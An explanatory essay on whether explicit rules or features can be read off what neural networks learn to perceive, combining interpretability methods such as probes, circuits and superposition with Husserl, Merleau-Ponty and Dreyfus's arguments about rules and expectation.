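# Can explicit rules or features be read off what neural networks learn to perceive?

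## What does it mean to read a rule or a feature off a neural network?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A computer adjusts the numbers in it, example by example, until the chain gives useful answers, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog or a good guess at the next frame of a video. The network's builders choose the form of the arithmetic and the examples but not the numbers, and they usually cannot explain why the finished numbers work. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Philosophers of perception and interpretability researchers disagree about whether anyone can recover what a network has learned and write it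 down as features or rules.

### From pixels to activity

A black-and-white photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. A unit (or neuron) takes a small patch of that grid, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant called the bias. Most image networks then turn negative totals into zero. The unit applies the same weights to patches across the whole picture, producing a new grid that shows where it responded and how strongly.

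Many such units side by side make a layer, and the next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the grids that the layer below produces. Units higher up therefore depend on larger regions of the image. For example, if the first two layers both use 3 by 3 patches, a unit in the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern of activity that an image produces inside the network is the network's perceptual representation of the image.

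A single unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let white be 1 and black be 0, and give the unit these nine weights and a bias of −2:

```
  weights        patch A        patch B
 1   0  -1       1  1  0        1  1  1
 1   0  -1       1  1  0        0  0  0
 1   0  -1       1  1  0        0  0  0
```

Patch A contains a vertical edge, white on the left and black on the right. The three pixels in its left column contribute 1 each, the middle column is multiplied by zero, and the black right column contributes nothing. The sum is 3, the bias lowers it to 1, and the unit outputs 1. Patch B contains a horizontal edge. Its top left pixel contributes 1 and its top right pixel contributes −1, so the sum is 0. The bias lowers it to −2, and the unit outputs 0. The unit therefore responds to the vertical edge but not to the horizontal one.

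A computer can learn weights like these. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds a smaller edge detector with two weights, 1 and −1, and then has a computer find them from a random start. The computer compares the unit's output with the wanted output, adjusts each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. After ten rounds on one image of 6 by 8 pixels, the weights in one run were about 1.04 and −0.93. Anyone could have written down these two weights, but according to D2L, with larger patches and several layers it may be impossible to specify by hand what each unit should do.

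A person's guess at the rules a network uses might also be wrong. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them in photos, which someone writing rules for "fish" would probably not think of first.

### Features, circuits and rules

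A feature is a property of the input that something in the network responds to. In the worked example, the feature is the vertical edge, and the unit responds to it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for the thing in the picture. A feature can also be tracked by a direction in the space of activity, which is a weighted mix of units. Such a mix can track a property that none of its units tracks alone.

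A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which some are computed from others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits by hand in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs. One unit detects cars, and the weights leading into it make it respond more to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top, roughly where a person would draw them.

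In the next layer, the same network spreads the car feature over a number of units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. For example, two units can represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, reading the activity along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and turning negative numbers into zero leaves only the first feature. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs, but it makes the network harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, one weight amounts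 to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about most large networks. A unit that answers to several unrelated things may do so for other reasons, as Barez and colleagues stress. It has nonetheless shaped the field's favourite tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum:

activity ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

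Each φ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each α is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so a handful of directions must account for the whole pattern. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, but they dispute how many of these directions the original network uses at all.

An explicit rule is a statement, in logic or code, that gives an output for stated conditions and that a person or computer can apply without the network. The edge unit has one: *if all three left pixels are white and all three right pixels are black, answer 1; otherwise answer 0.* A rule's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. This rule's fidelity is 100% on the 512 possible patches of pure black and white pixels, but it can fail when some pixels are grey. If the left pixels are all 0.9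 and the right pixels are all black, the unit outputs 0.7 and the rule gives 0. A better rule would be "take the left total minus the right total minus 2, and never go below zero", but that nearly restates the unit's weights.

### Four tests

Claims to have read something off a network vary a great deal in strength. Four tests separate them, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Decoding. A property of the input can be predicted from the network's activity.
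2. Use. Changing the activity that carries the property changes the network's behaviour in the way the interpretation predicts.
3. Circuit. Researchers know which features and which weights compute it.
4. Replacement. Explicit rules or code can stand in for that computation with little loss.

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property of the input from the network's activity. To test whether a layer's activity distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, a researcher records that activity for thousands of labelled photographs, fits a probe to most of them, and checks its predictions on the rest. Accurate predictions show that the information is present, but not how much of the processing needed to extract it was done by the probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a standing disagreement: some researchers want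 the simplest probe available, so that its success can be attributed to the network, while others want the most powerful, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the activity. One check, which that study also uses, is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, little of its success comes from what the network learned.

A probe can decode a property from a network's activity even if the network does not use that property. For example, a network that sorts photographs of upright posts from those of horizontal beams might have a unit that tracks overall brightness, with every weight leading out of that unit set to zero. A probe will recover brightness almost perfectly, yet brightness makes no difference to the network's answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found something similar in BERT, a language model. In *Amnesic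 Probing*, they removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activity and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. BERT reads text, so the result does not carry over directly to vision, but the difference between decoding a property and showing that a network uses it does not depend on the kind of input. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) likewise cautions that it is not obvious what one can infer from a successful probe, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available and used information as well established.

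An intervention changes activity inside a network to test whether its behaviour changes as an interpretation predicts. It can remove a property or rewrite it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives an example of rewriting in a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe identifies the activity that corresponds to a black tile on square e4. The experimenter alters that activity and looks at the network's next moves. If they fit a board with that tile changed, the network was using that activity to keep track of the tile.

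That still doesn't show how the network computed the tile's position. Dog-head detectors are a clearer example because researchers have examined the weights behind them. InceptionV1 has units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Suppose that switching one off makes the network worse at recognising dogs, so the unit passes the test of use. The network could have built that unit in at least two ways. It could respond to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, or it could detect left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways and join them at the end. Switching off the final unit could do the same damage in both cases. Olah and colleagues found the two pathways only by following the weights, which also showed that each pathway inhibits the other until the network combines them. They add that this account is a simplification, since some parts of the head also influence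 the later detectors by more direct routes.

Simplifications of that kind separate a known circuit from a replacement. Suppose the edge unit has, besides its nine weights, 300 connections of weight 0.01 from elsewhere in the network. Anyone drawing the circuit would reasonably leave them out. But if all 300 sources are active at full strength, they add 3 to the total, as much as a perfect edge does, and a rule based on the drawing will then give the wrong answer. Olah and colleagues report many small weights whose role they do not understand, even in the curve detectors they studied most closely. Barez and colleagues note more generally that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour.

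Two trivial ways to pass the replacement test should not count. The first is to copy out the weights. A network is already code, so the test means something only if the new version is simpler and its parts stand for something a person can check. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially "in a format as explicit as pseudocode", the half-English notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. The second is to match the network's outputs without describing how it computes them. A table listing the right output for each of the 512 black and white patches has perfect fidelity to the edge unit but doesn't show that columns matter. Many different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so fidelity counts for more when the rule replaces a computation that somebody has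 already traced.

### The ball behind the screen

Reading off a rule or feature is easiest for a label such as "dog", which comes from a fixed list, which people can check against the picture, and which the network learned to give. Much of perception involves no such label. For example, when people watch a red ball roll from left to right and pass behind a screen, they look to the right-hand edge before the ball gets there. They would be surprised if it came out blue, came out at once, or never came out. Anticipatory structure is what a system's present state already determines about what it expects to encounter next, or about what is out of view, such as the far side of the ball. For a network trained to predict video, "expects" need only mean that its present activity leads to some predictions and not others.

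One difficulty is that the thing to decode is not in the picture. If the screen is 40 centimetres wide, a ball moving at 20 centimetres a second stays hidden for two seconds and a ball at twice that speed for one. Halfway through, the two films can show exactly the same frame, a screen and no ball. Whatever distinguishes the two expectations has to be in activity left over from earlier frames. There is also no fixed list of answers. The expectation covers when and where the ball will appear and what it will look like, with degrees of confidence, and it shifts if there is a wall behind the screen or a hand reaching in from the side. A researcher who trains a probe has to choose in advance which of these to ask about. (Mathematicians do have an exact definition of everything that a past implies about the future, though having a definition is not the same as finding the thing in a network.)

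Probes can also mislead here because they can do the prediction themselves. Suppose the network's activity encodes only where the ball vanished and its speed. The ball's position two seconds later is the old position plus twice the speed, a weighted sum that even the simplest probe can compute. So the probe will recover the future position even from a network that has never worked it out. A better test is to change the stored speed and see whether the network's own prediction of the ball's return moves by the right amount. Even a clean result would cover only one of the many expectations the scene supports.

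### What the disagreement is about

Philosophers who follow Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Hubert Dreyfus hold that patterns learned in this way do not break down into rules, or into symbols that each stand for something. Olah and colleagues claim nearly the opposite about image networks. They say that features are the fundamental units, that weights join features into circuits, and that people can study and understand both rigorously. They called these claims speculative and acknowledged that their community was divided. Williams and colleagues doubt a premise that both camps may share, that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, because their claims tend to concern different tests. Decoding an edge from a network or successfully intervening on its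 dog detector is good evidence that the network contains parts with meanings. Someone who denies that perception reduces to rules can accept both results, because their denial is about whether rules could replace what was learned. That denial applies to perceiving the ball behind the screen at least as much as to applying the label "dog".

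## Why did philosophers think that perception's expectations cannot be written as rules?

Someone who looks at a house from the street sees only its front, but expects it to have a back. If they walked round and found a painted board held up by props, they would be surprised, even if they had never thought about the back. Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it), called such expectations the object's horizon. The inner horizon of a house includes its back and its rooms, while its outer horizon includes surroundings that might come to matter, such as a garden behind it. The ball behind the screen also has a horizon, made up largely of expectations about when and where it will come out.

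Husserl explained these expectations partly by association, writing that "the similar reminds me of the similar" (quoted in Dreyfus, 2002, *Intelligence without representation*). Someone who has seen many houses from several sides expects a house with a similar front to have a similar back. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used phenomenology to criticise artificial intelligence for much of his career, thought Husserl also had something closer to a computer program in mind.

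### A rule for the back of the house

Husserl's word for an object as someone experiences it is *noema*. The noema of the house includes the back that the viewer takes it to have, whether or not the real house has one. On Dreyfus's reading, a noema is a mental representation, and it contains a rule that says what else to expect of an object of that type. Written out for the house, the rule might begin like this:

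- If I walk to the left, a side wall will appear, joined to the front at the corner.
- If I keep walking, the front will disappear and a back wall of about the same width will appear.
- If the door opens, I will see a room and not the sky.

Nobody recites such sentences while looking at a house, but the reading requires that somebody could write them all down. Dreyfus (2012), in *Introductory essay*, attributes to Husserl the view that the background of experience is a collection of implicit states that a person can, in principle, always make explicit. *Representational and Nonrepresentational Intentionality* supports the comparison, finding Husserl's account of the noema close to the representational theory of mind, which holds that people are directed at things through inner items that stand for them.

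If perception works like that, a programmer could try to type the expectations in. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) reports that Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, thought a few million facts about objects would give a computer common sense. Knowing which of those facts matter at a given moment was harder. Minsky's answer was the frame, a stored description of a typical situation that lists its essential features and gives default values for the rest. A frame for a birthday party might list a child, guests, presents and a cake, with candles on the cake by default. A program that has identified the party but has no data on the cake then fills in the candles, much as someone who has seen only the front of a house assumes it has a back. Dreyfus points out that Husserl had already proposed such a structure and called it a "frame".

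### Choosing the right frame

A frame separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but only once the program has the right frame. Suppose that a program's camera shows a room with a cake, candles, people in dark clothes and a crying child. Dreyfus's objection then runs as follows:

1. To know which of these facts matter, the program needs the right frame. It could be the one for a birthday party or the one for a gathering after a funeral.
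2. To choose between them, the program has to decide what counts as evidence. The dark clothes probably do and the colour of the carpet probably doesn't.
3. But deciding what counts as evidence is deciding which facts matter, which was the job of the frame. So the program needs a further frame for recognising occasions of this kind.
4. The further frame also fits some situations and not others, so the program has to recognise that it is in one of the right ones. That takes yet another frame, and so on without end.

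Dreyfus concluded that the whole approach was mistaken, not merely unfinished. In his account, AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s put the problem off by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which the designers fixed in advance the few features that could matter. Outside a micro-world, there is no fixed list of features that could matter. Someone betting on a horse can usually get by with its age, past results, jockey and competitors. But occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner decides the race, and an experienced bettor who comes across such a fact sees that it matters.

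The regress assumes that a program can pick a frame only by consulting another frame. A mechanism that responds to candles without first looking up whether they matter stops the regress. The edge detector with nine weights is such a mechanism, since its weights already determine which pixels count. So the argument works against the idea that perceivers look up everything they expect, but it doesn't show that nobody could write down what the mechanism that stops the regress does. Dreyfus agrees that something other than a frame has to stop the regress, and he took his account of it from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French author of *Phenomenology of Perception*.

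### How the past changes what people see

Merleau-Ponty also objected to association as an explanation. A house front resembles other house fronts, but also a cereal box, a cliff and sometimes a face. It can remind a viewer of the backs of houses rather than the backs of cereal boxes only if the viewer already takes it for the front of a house. Association therefore depends on the recognition it was supposed to explain.

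He also rejected the idea that a perceived object is a rule, saying that a table is for him "not a law or rule governing the parade of phenomena" (quoted in Borrett, Kelly and Kwan, 2000, *Phenomenology, dynamical neural networks and brain function*). People presume that a table will look different when seen from the door because they see a table with a definite shape. They do not infer that there is a table from the way its appearances change.

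In Merleau-Ponty's alternative, what people learn changes how things look to them, rather than being stored and then added to what they see. Dreyfus gives the example of a city whose streets look different to someone who has spent months finding their way around it. Merleau-Ponty calls the loop behind this the intentional arc. If a person's response to a situation turns out badly, they come to distinguish that situation from others that used to look the same. The next time, it looks different and calls for a different response.

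A tendency towards what Merleau-Ponty called maximal grip drives the loop. Visitors to a gallery step back from a large painting and lean in to a small one until they can take in both the whole and the parts, usually without thinking about distance. Dreyfus similarly describes an expert tennis player who senses whether the swing is getting closer to or further from what the situation needs, but could not say what the ideal swing would be. On this view, a person facing the front of the house already feels drawn to go round and get a better look at the back.

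That explains why someone might walk round the house better than it explains their surprise at the props. A drainpipe on the back wall would not surprise them but a missing back wall would, so something in their state must distinguish the two before they get there. Their state therefore has anticipatory structure, even if that structure is part of how solid the front looks.

Merleau-Ponty's best-known evidence comes from a patient called Schneider, who had a shell-splinter wound in the back of the head. Schneider could not bend a finger on request with his eyes shut, but he could take a match from a box and light a lamp quickly and precisely. He could take hold of his nose but not point to it. Borrett and colleagues infer that grasping and pointing rely on different ways of knowing where something is, and that only pointing treats the place as a location in objective space. One patient can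 show that a person may lose the ability to point and keep the ability to grasp, but the case does not settle whether grasping relies on some other representation of place that Schneider could use only to grasp.

### From novice to expert

Dreyfus's 2002 paper describes what becomes of rules as an adult learns a skill by instruction. He distinguishes five stages, here with his example of driving:

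| Stage | What the driver does | What becomes of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour | The rules mention only things that a beginner can recognise |
| Advanced beginner | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | The rules mention things that the driver has learned to recognise from examples |
| Competent | On an exit ramp, considers speed, road surface and time, then chooses between easing off and braking | Too many things might matter, so the driver looks for new rules for deciding on a plan, and the plan then settles what to ignore |
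| Proficient | Sees at once that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it | The driver uses rules only to choose the response |
| Expert | Slows down without comparing alternatives | The driver consults no rules |

Chess players go through the same stages. A novice learns a value for each piece and a rule for exchanges. A grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality, even though that leaves hardly any time for analysis. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

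These stages are based on descriptions of what learning is like, not on measurements of learners. The descriptions are good evidence that experts do not consciously apply rules, which experts are in a position to know, but much weaker evidence about what happens in an expert's brain. Dreyfus's own account of expertise even includes something that resembles a rule. He writes that the expert's brain gradually divides situations into finer classes, each linked to one action. "In situations of class 31,407, do this" is a rule if somebody can say which situations belong to the class. Dreyfus doubts that anyone can, because he thinks words do not capture the sound of a straining engine and there are more situations than anyone could name.

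### Expectations in the hidden units

Neural networks appealed to Dreyfus because they learn from examples without storing them. A trained network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but it cannot retrieve any particular example. Some psychologists objected that this was only association under a new name, and Dreyfus responded with a proposal about expectation.

In networks that model the brain better, he wrote, the hidden units (those between input and output) are already active when an input arrives, so the output depends on this earlier activity as well as on the input. The inputs leading up to the current situation produced that activity, so it "might be said to correspond to the expectations and perspective" that an expert brings to the situation.

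Dreyfus makes this proposal under a heading about feed-forward networks, but it needs a different kind of network. In a plain feed-forward classifier, activity passes once from input to output, and the next image starts from nothing. A recurrent network carries some of its activity over:

```
feed-forward:  activity now = f(W × input now)
recurrent:     activity now = f(W × input now + U × activity before)
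```

W and U are weights, and f can be the step that turns negative numbers into zero. To see the difference, take a single recurrent unit with W = 1 and U = 0.5, whose activity starts at zero. Its input is the distance the ball has visibly moved since the last frame. That is 2 for a slow ball, 4 for a fast one, and 0 once the ball is behind the screen:

```
                        frame 1   frame 2   frame 3 (hidden)
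slow ball   input          2         2         0
            activity       2         3         1.5
fast ball   input          4         4         0
            activity       4         6         3
```

In the third frame the inputs are identical, but the activity still distinguishes the slow ball from the fast one. Setting U to 0 makes the unit feed-forward, and the activity is then 0 in both cases. A feed-forward network carries no activity over from earlier frames, so it can distinguish the two balls only if it receives several frames at once. It can still have expectations of another sort, since a network trained on enough houses might respond to the front of a house with activity that specifies something about the back. But it lacks what Dreyfus described, a state that is already there when the input arrives.

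A recurrent network therefore keeps the effects of its training in its weights, which change slowly, and traces of the last few frames in its activity, which changes with every input. Yoshimi (2011), in *Phenomenology and Connectionism*, presents a mathematical framework linking Husserl's phenomenology to neural networks. It similarly separates the fast dynamics of consciousness and neural activity from the slower dynamics by which knowledge changes. The expectations Dreyfus describes belong to the fast activity, although the slow weights determine what that activity leads to.

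Dreyfus reported no experiment to test his proposal, and he worded it cautiously ("might be said to correspond"). Activity left over from earlier frames is not necessarily an expectation. The 1.5 and the 3 in the table count as expectations only if the rest of the network uses them to predict when the ball will come out.

Dreyfus also doubted how far such networks could go. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (Dreyfus, 1996) says that neural-network theory supports Merleau-Ponty but is a long way from producing an intentional arc. In 2002 he stressed that any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network may generalise from its examples differently from its designer. Human beings generalise alike, he suggested, because they share a brain structure, a body that determines what they come across early and often, and a sense of what counts as satisfying.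 He thought the odds were "overwhelming" against a network without a body seeing the similarities that people see. He was too pessimistic about many visible features, since InceptionV1 has no body and still learned detectors for wheels, windows and dogs' heads. But some image networks recognise elephants by their hide and fish by the fishermen's fingers, which suggests that he was right to worry.

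### Networks that settle

Two years before Dreyfus made his proposal, Borrett and colleagues had described a network closer to what he needed. Yoon, Borrett and Kwan had trained a recurrent network on sequences of images of two simple objects turning and moving through space. Each object had four sequences of nine images, and each sequence ended in a standard view of the object. After training, the researchers gave the network a single view and let it run. It produced one image after another until it settled on the standard view, even from some views that were not in its training data. A state that a network settles into this way is called an attractor.

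Borrett and colleagues say that the network could anticipate the next image without any explicit representation of the object beyond the image. They take this to match Merleau-Ponty's description, in which an object is never complete and each view of it points to further views. Later work, called computational phenomenology, has tried to extend this approach to deep learning.

The network does show that a system can produce coming views without a programmer giving it a three-dimensional model or a rule of perspective. But the trained network may still contain a representation of the object, because Borrett and colleagues do not report looking inside it for one. Its state must at least differ between the two objects to reach the right standard view for each. The expectations it captures are also much more limited than a horizon. From a given starting state, the network can run in only one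 way, towards the standard view, whereas a person in front of a house expects one thing if they walk to the left, another if they walk to the right, and something else if the door opens.

Dreyfus found a richer model in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in rabbits' brains as they sniffed. Freeman reported that every neuron in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, takes part in every smell. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the others also shifted. Freeman pictured the activity as a ball rolling in a landscape with many hollows, where each hollow is an attractor and learning reshapes the whole landscape. According to Dreyfus's 2007 essay, an attractor prepares the rabbit to eat rather than representing a carrot or its smell.

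In that essay Dreyfus had become wary of the word "expectations", which he had used himself in 2002. Freeman also spoke of expectations in the rabbit's brain, and Dreyfus calls this "bad phenomenology" in a note. He argues that a rabbit approaching a carrot need not expect any goal state. It needs only a learned estimate of the reward to come, so that its brain can switch to another response when the estimate drops. An estimate of reward is still an expectation, but it contains very little information. The rabbit could learn from it that things are going badly, but not that the carrot has rolled behind a stone.

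### Did Husserl believe in the rule?

Husserl's defenders say that Dreyfus attacked a position Husserl never held. *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality* (Lotz, 2007) calls it "wrongheaded" to describe Husserl as a cognitivist, and argues that Dreyfus misunderstood what Husserl wrote about practical activity and the lived body. *Husserl and the Representational Theory of Mind* (McIntyre, 1986) accepts that Husserl was an early theorist of mental representation, but denies that he reduced meaning to the kind of formal symbol manipulation a computer program performs, or gave horizons the structure of sentences.

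Other defenders find two processes in Husserl. A habitual one, which involves the body, is at work whenever anyone perceives anything. An explicit one starts when someone attends to a particular property and makes a judgement about it. Someone going downstairs in the dark relies on habit for the height of each step. If a step is missing, they stop, feel for the edge and form a belief about where it is. After enough trips, that belief becomes part of the habit. On this account, explicit beliefs can develop from a horizon and later become part of it again, but the horizon itself is not a store of beliefs that someone could read out.

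Sowa, in *Episodic and Non-Episodic Intentionality*, thinks that Husserl made a different mistake. Husserl had introduced "empty intentions", which are directed at the unseen sides of a thing without picturing them. Sowa calls the idea a misconception and stresses habitual knowledge and belief instead. That fits the surprise at the props, since a person can know for years that houses have backs without ever thinking about it.

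If the defenders are right, Dreyfus was wrong about Husserl, but his argument against Minsky still stands, because the regress depends on how frames work and not on who first thought of them. The two-process reading would also remove much of the disagreement between Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, since both would then say that perceivers ordinarily expect things without consulting a rule.

### Following a rule and fitting one

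Rules might describe what perceivers do even if perceivers don't follow them. When Dreyfus denies that experts follow rules, he means that they don't consult them, as a novice driver consults the instruction to shift to second gear at ten miles an hour. A rule describes what someone does if it correctly predicts their response under the conditions it states, even if they have never heard of the rule.

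One of Merleau-Ponty's comparisons shows that a thing can fit a rule without following one. A soap bubble starts as a misshapen film and ends as a sphere. Each bit of soap responds only to the forces next to it, and the final shape plays no part in the process. Yet a short rule describes the result very well: the film takes the shape with the smallest area for the air inside it. Dreyfus makes a similar comparison with a river, which flows downhill without representing the lowest point. The edge detector doesn't follow a rule either, yet a written rule matches it on every black and white patch. Someone can therefore accept the whole five-stage account and still expect to find rules that describe what experts do.

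Dreyfus denies not only that experts consult rules but also that skill needs representations in the brain, at least ones that anybody could interpret as standing for something. *Representation and deliberate action* points out that what people mean by a representation depends on the level at which they look for it. At one extreme, it is something the perceiver is conscious of. Introspection cannot support Dreyfus's claim about the brain, and *Doing Without Representation* notes that one of his two arguments for it draws on neural-network research and a theory of animal learning.

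This argument leaves open whether rules of some kind describe perception. Dreyfus reports that Freeman programmed his model of the brain on a computer, and a program is a set of rules for getting from one state to the next. But Dreyfus denies that the parts of such a program stand for things like carrots. The claim worth arguing about is therefore the narrower one that no rules *about walls, speeds, edges or other things people perceive* describe what a perceiver has learned.

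Dreyfus gives three reasons for this narrower claim: situations are too many to list, words do not capture what experts respond to, and almost anything can turn out to matter. The first two mainly show that a teacher could not pass the skill on by giving instructions. A computer can easily hold 50,000 rules, and a program that measures pitch and load might tell a racing engine from a straining one without having a word for either sound. The horse with the allergy is a harder case, because a rule written in advance would have to cover facts that nobody thought to include. Even so, a trained network is finite, and whatever it has learned to respond to is in its weights. Timothy van Gelder, a philosopher whom Dreyfus quotes in support, says that a system's inner workings can be so complex "as to defy description in representational terms". Showing that this is true of a particular network would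 require examining what its hidden units respond to. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, had already discussed in 1988 how far anyone could interpret such units.

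## Does learning without rules mean that no rules can be found afterwards?

Nobody gives an image network rules for recognising dogs, but a short rule might still fit what the trained network does, just as one fits the shape of a soap bubble, which follows no rule. Showing that no such rule can fit the network takes a further argument. Dreyfus and Dreyfus offered one in 1988, and three other philosophers offered another in 2023.

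### A network that learned about families

Dreyfus and Dreyfus were arguing against an idea that they trace from Plato through Leibniz to Minsky, that anyone who acts intelligently in some domain must have a theory of it. By a theory they mean a set of features that are the same in every context, plus principles that connect them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Symbolic AI assumes that intelligent behaviour in any domain depends on a theory of that domain.
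2. A network with several layers can learn the right associations in a domain even though nobody has given it the features such a theory would use.
3. When researchers look inside the trained network, most of its units do not correspond to features that people use.
4. Researchers can always invent features that fit the units, but teaching the network one more association will change some of them.
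5. So the invented features are not the structure of the domain, and nobody could base a theory of the domain on them.

The evidence for the third step is a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. People describe families by features such as generation and nationality, but Hinton did not give these to the network. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a few of the trained units corresponded roughly to such features, but most had no meaning anyone could state. Even a unit that was more active for one feature also responded to others. When training started from some sets of random weights, the network seemed to learn its associations without obviously using everyday features.

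Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the results of such searches "equivocal", which is fair. But a unit with no clear meaning of its own can still take part in a mix that has one. Suppose that two units (invented here, not Hinton's) respond to four kinds of people as follows:

```
                          unit 1   unit 2   sum   difference
older,   nationality A       2        1      3        1
older,   nationality B       1        2      3       -1
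younger, nationality A       1        0      1        1
younger, nationality B       0        1      1       -1
```

An activity of 1 in the first unit could come from an older person of nationality B or a younger person of nationality A. The second unit is just as ambiguous. But the sum of the two activities gives the generation exactly, and their difference gives the nationality. Hinton's units may not have worked like this, but we can't show that the features are missing by counting units that have no meaning on their own.

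### One more training pair

The claim about invented features doesn't depend on Hinton's results. Dreyfus and Dreyfus consider a layered network of all-or-nothing units in which activity flows only forward. Each unit in the first hidden layer responds to some set of input patterns. Anyone can make up a name for that set and say that the unit detects that feature. Units in the next layer respond to sets of first-layer patterns, which can be named too, and so on up to the output. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call these "highly abstract features". They object that such features need not last, because if the network learns to give a new answer to some input, at least one unit must now respond to a different set of patterns.

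A single unit is enough to show this. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, and it outputs 1 if their total reaches a threshold of 2. Suppose that the trainer wants 0 for the pattern 1 1 0 and that training raises the threshold to 3:

```
inputs        total     threshold 2   threshold 3
1 1 1           3            1             1
1 1 0           2            1             0
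1 0 1           2            1             0
0 1 1           2            1             0
all others    0 or 1         0             0
```

Before retraining, the unit detects when at least two inputs are on, and afterwards it detects when all three are. The feature has changed, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus said it would, but a short, exact rule describes the unit both times.

Training could also have left the threshold at 2 and changed the weights to 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2. The total for 1 1 0 is then 1.8, so the unit outputs 0, as the trainer wanted, but it still outputs 1 for 1 0 1 and 0 1 1. Its rule is now "the third input is on, and so is at least one other". Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked in 1988 what makes two inputs the same type, and Dreyfus repeated this worry about generalising in 2002. They are right that the training examples alone do not determine which generalisation is correct, but anyone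 who reads the weights can see which one this unit has made.

The argument therefore counts against the idea that a network must contain a fixed theory of its domain. It does not show that a trained network has no rules, since the network could have rules at each stage of training even if they later change. Nor does it show that most features are unstable, because only one unit has to change, and that could be the output unit. Engineers often reuse the activity of a late layer from a network trained for one task in a different task, which would not work if every new association required new features throughout the network.

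Dreyfus and Dreyfus have a stronger case that invented features explain little. Three inputs have eight possible patterns, but thirty have more than a billion. If a unit responds to an irregular half of them, naming that half explains nothing. The unit in the table has short rules because its weights are equal, and nobody can assume that the units of a real network are as regular.

They also suggest that everyday physics may have no theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn to tell typical cases apart and respond to each. If so, a full description of what the child expects when a cup tips over might be a very long list of cases. Retraining a unit doesn't test this claim about how short a description can be.

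### From "not yet" to "not by nature"

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, use the term "non-decomposability" for the claim that a network's processing does not break down into operations on symbols, preferring it to the vaguer "uninterpretability". They compare trained networks with Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of experience, and they reject the view that networks work by manipulating symbols. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

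1. A mark in a computer is a symbol because somebody has decided what it stands for. In a neural network, people decide this only for the inputs and outputs.
2. Engineers call a layer's activity a representation, or an embedding, because they can reuse it for other tasks. But an embedding belongs to one image and not to a general property, and it may be a representation only for the engineer.
3. Researchers can interpret parts of some networks, but they are nowhere near decomposing a network into operations on symbols.
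4. So networks are non-decomposable, and some processes might be non-decomposable by nature.

A general rule can hold across embeddings even though each one belongs to a single image. Similarly, each thermometer reading belongs to one moment, but the height of the column tracks temperature in general. In the family example, generation corresponds to the sum of two activities, which anyone can compute for each person.

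Beckmann and colleagues also point out that nobody can recover an image from its embedding, because infinitely many images can produce the same embedding. The embedding can still represent something, since activity that stands for "dog" has to ignore many differences between photographs of dogs. An embedding with enough detail to rebuild the exact photograph would be closer to a copy.

More precisely, they claim that networks are not "elementwise representational", meaning that not every variable, relation and parameter in a network represents something in the phenomenon. The same is true of many ordinary programs. A program that alphabetizes names follows explicit rules, but it may need a temporary store while it swaps two names, and that store represents nothing outside the program. A network could likewise have elements that represent nothing and still have rules that somebody could write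 down.

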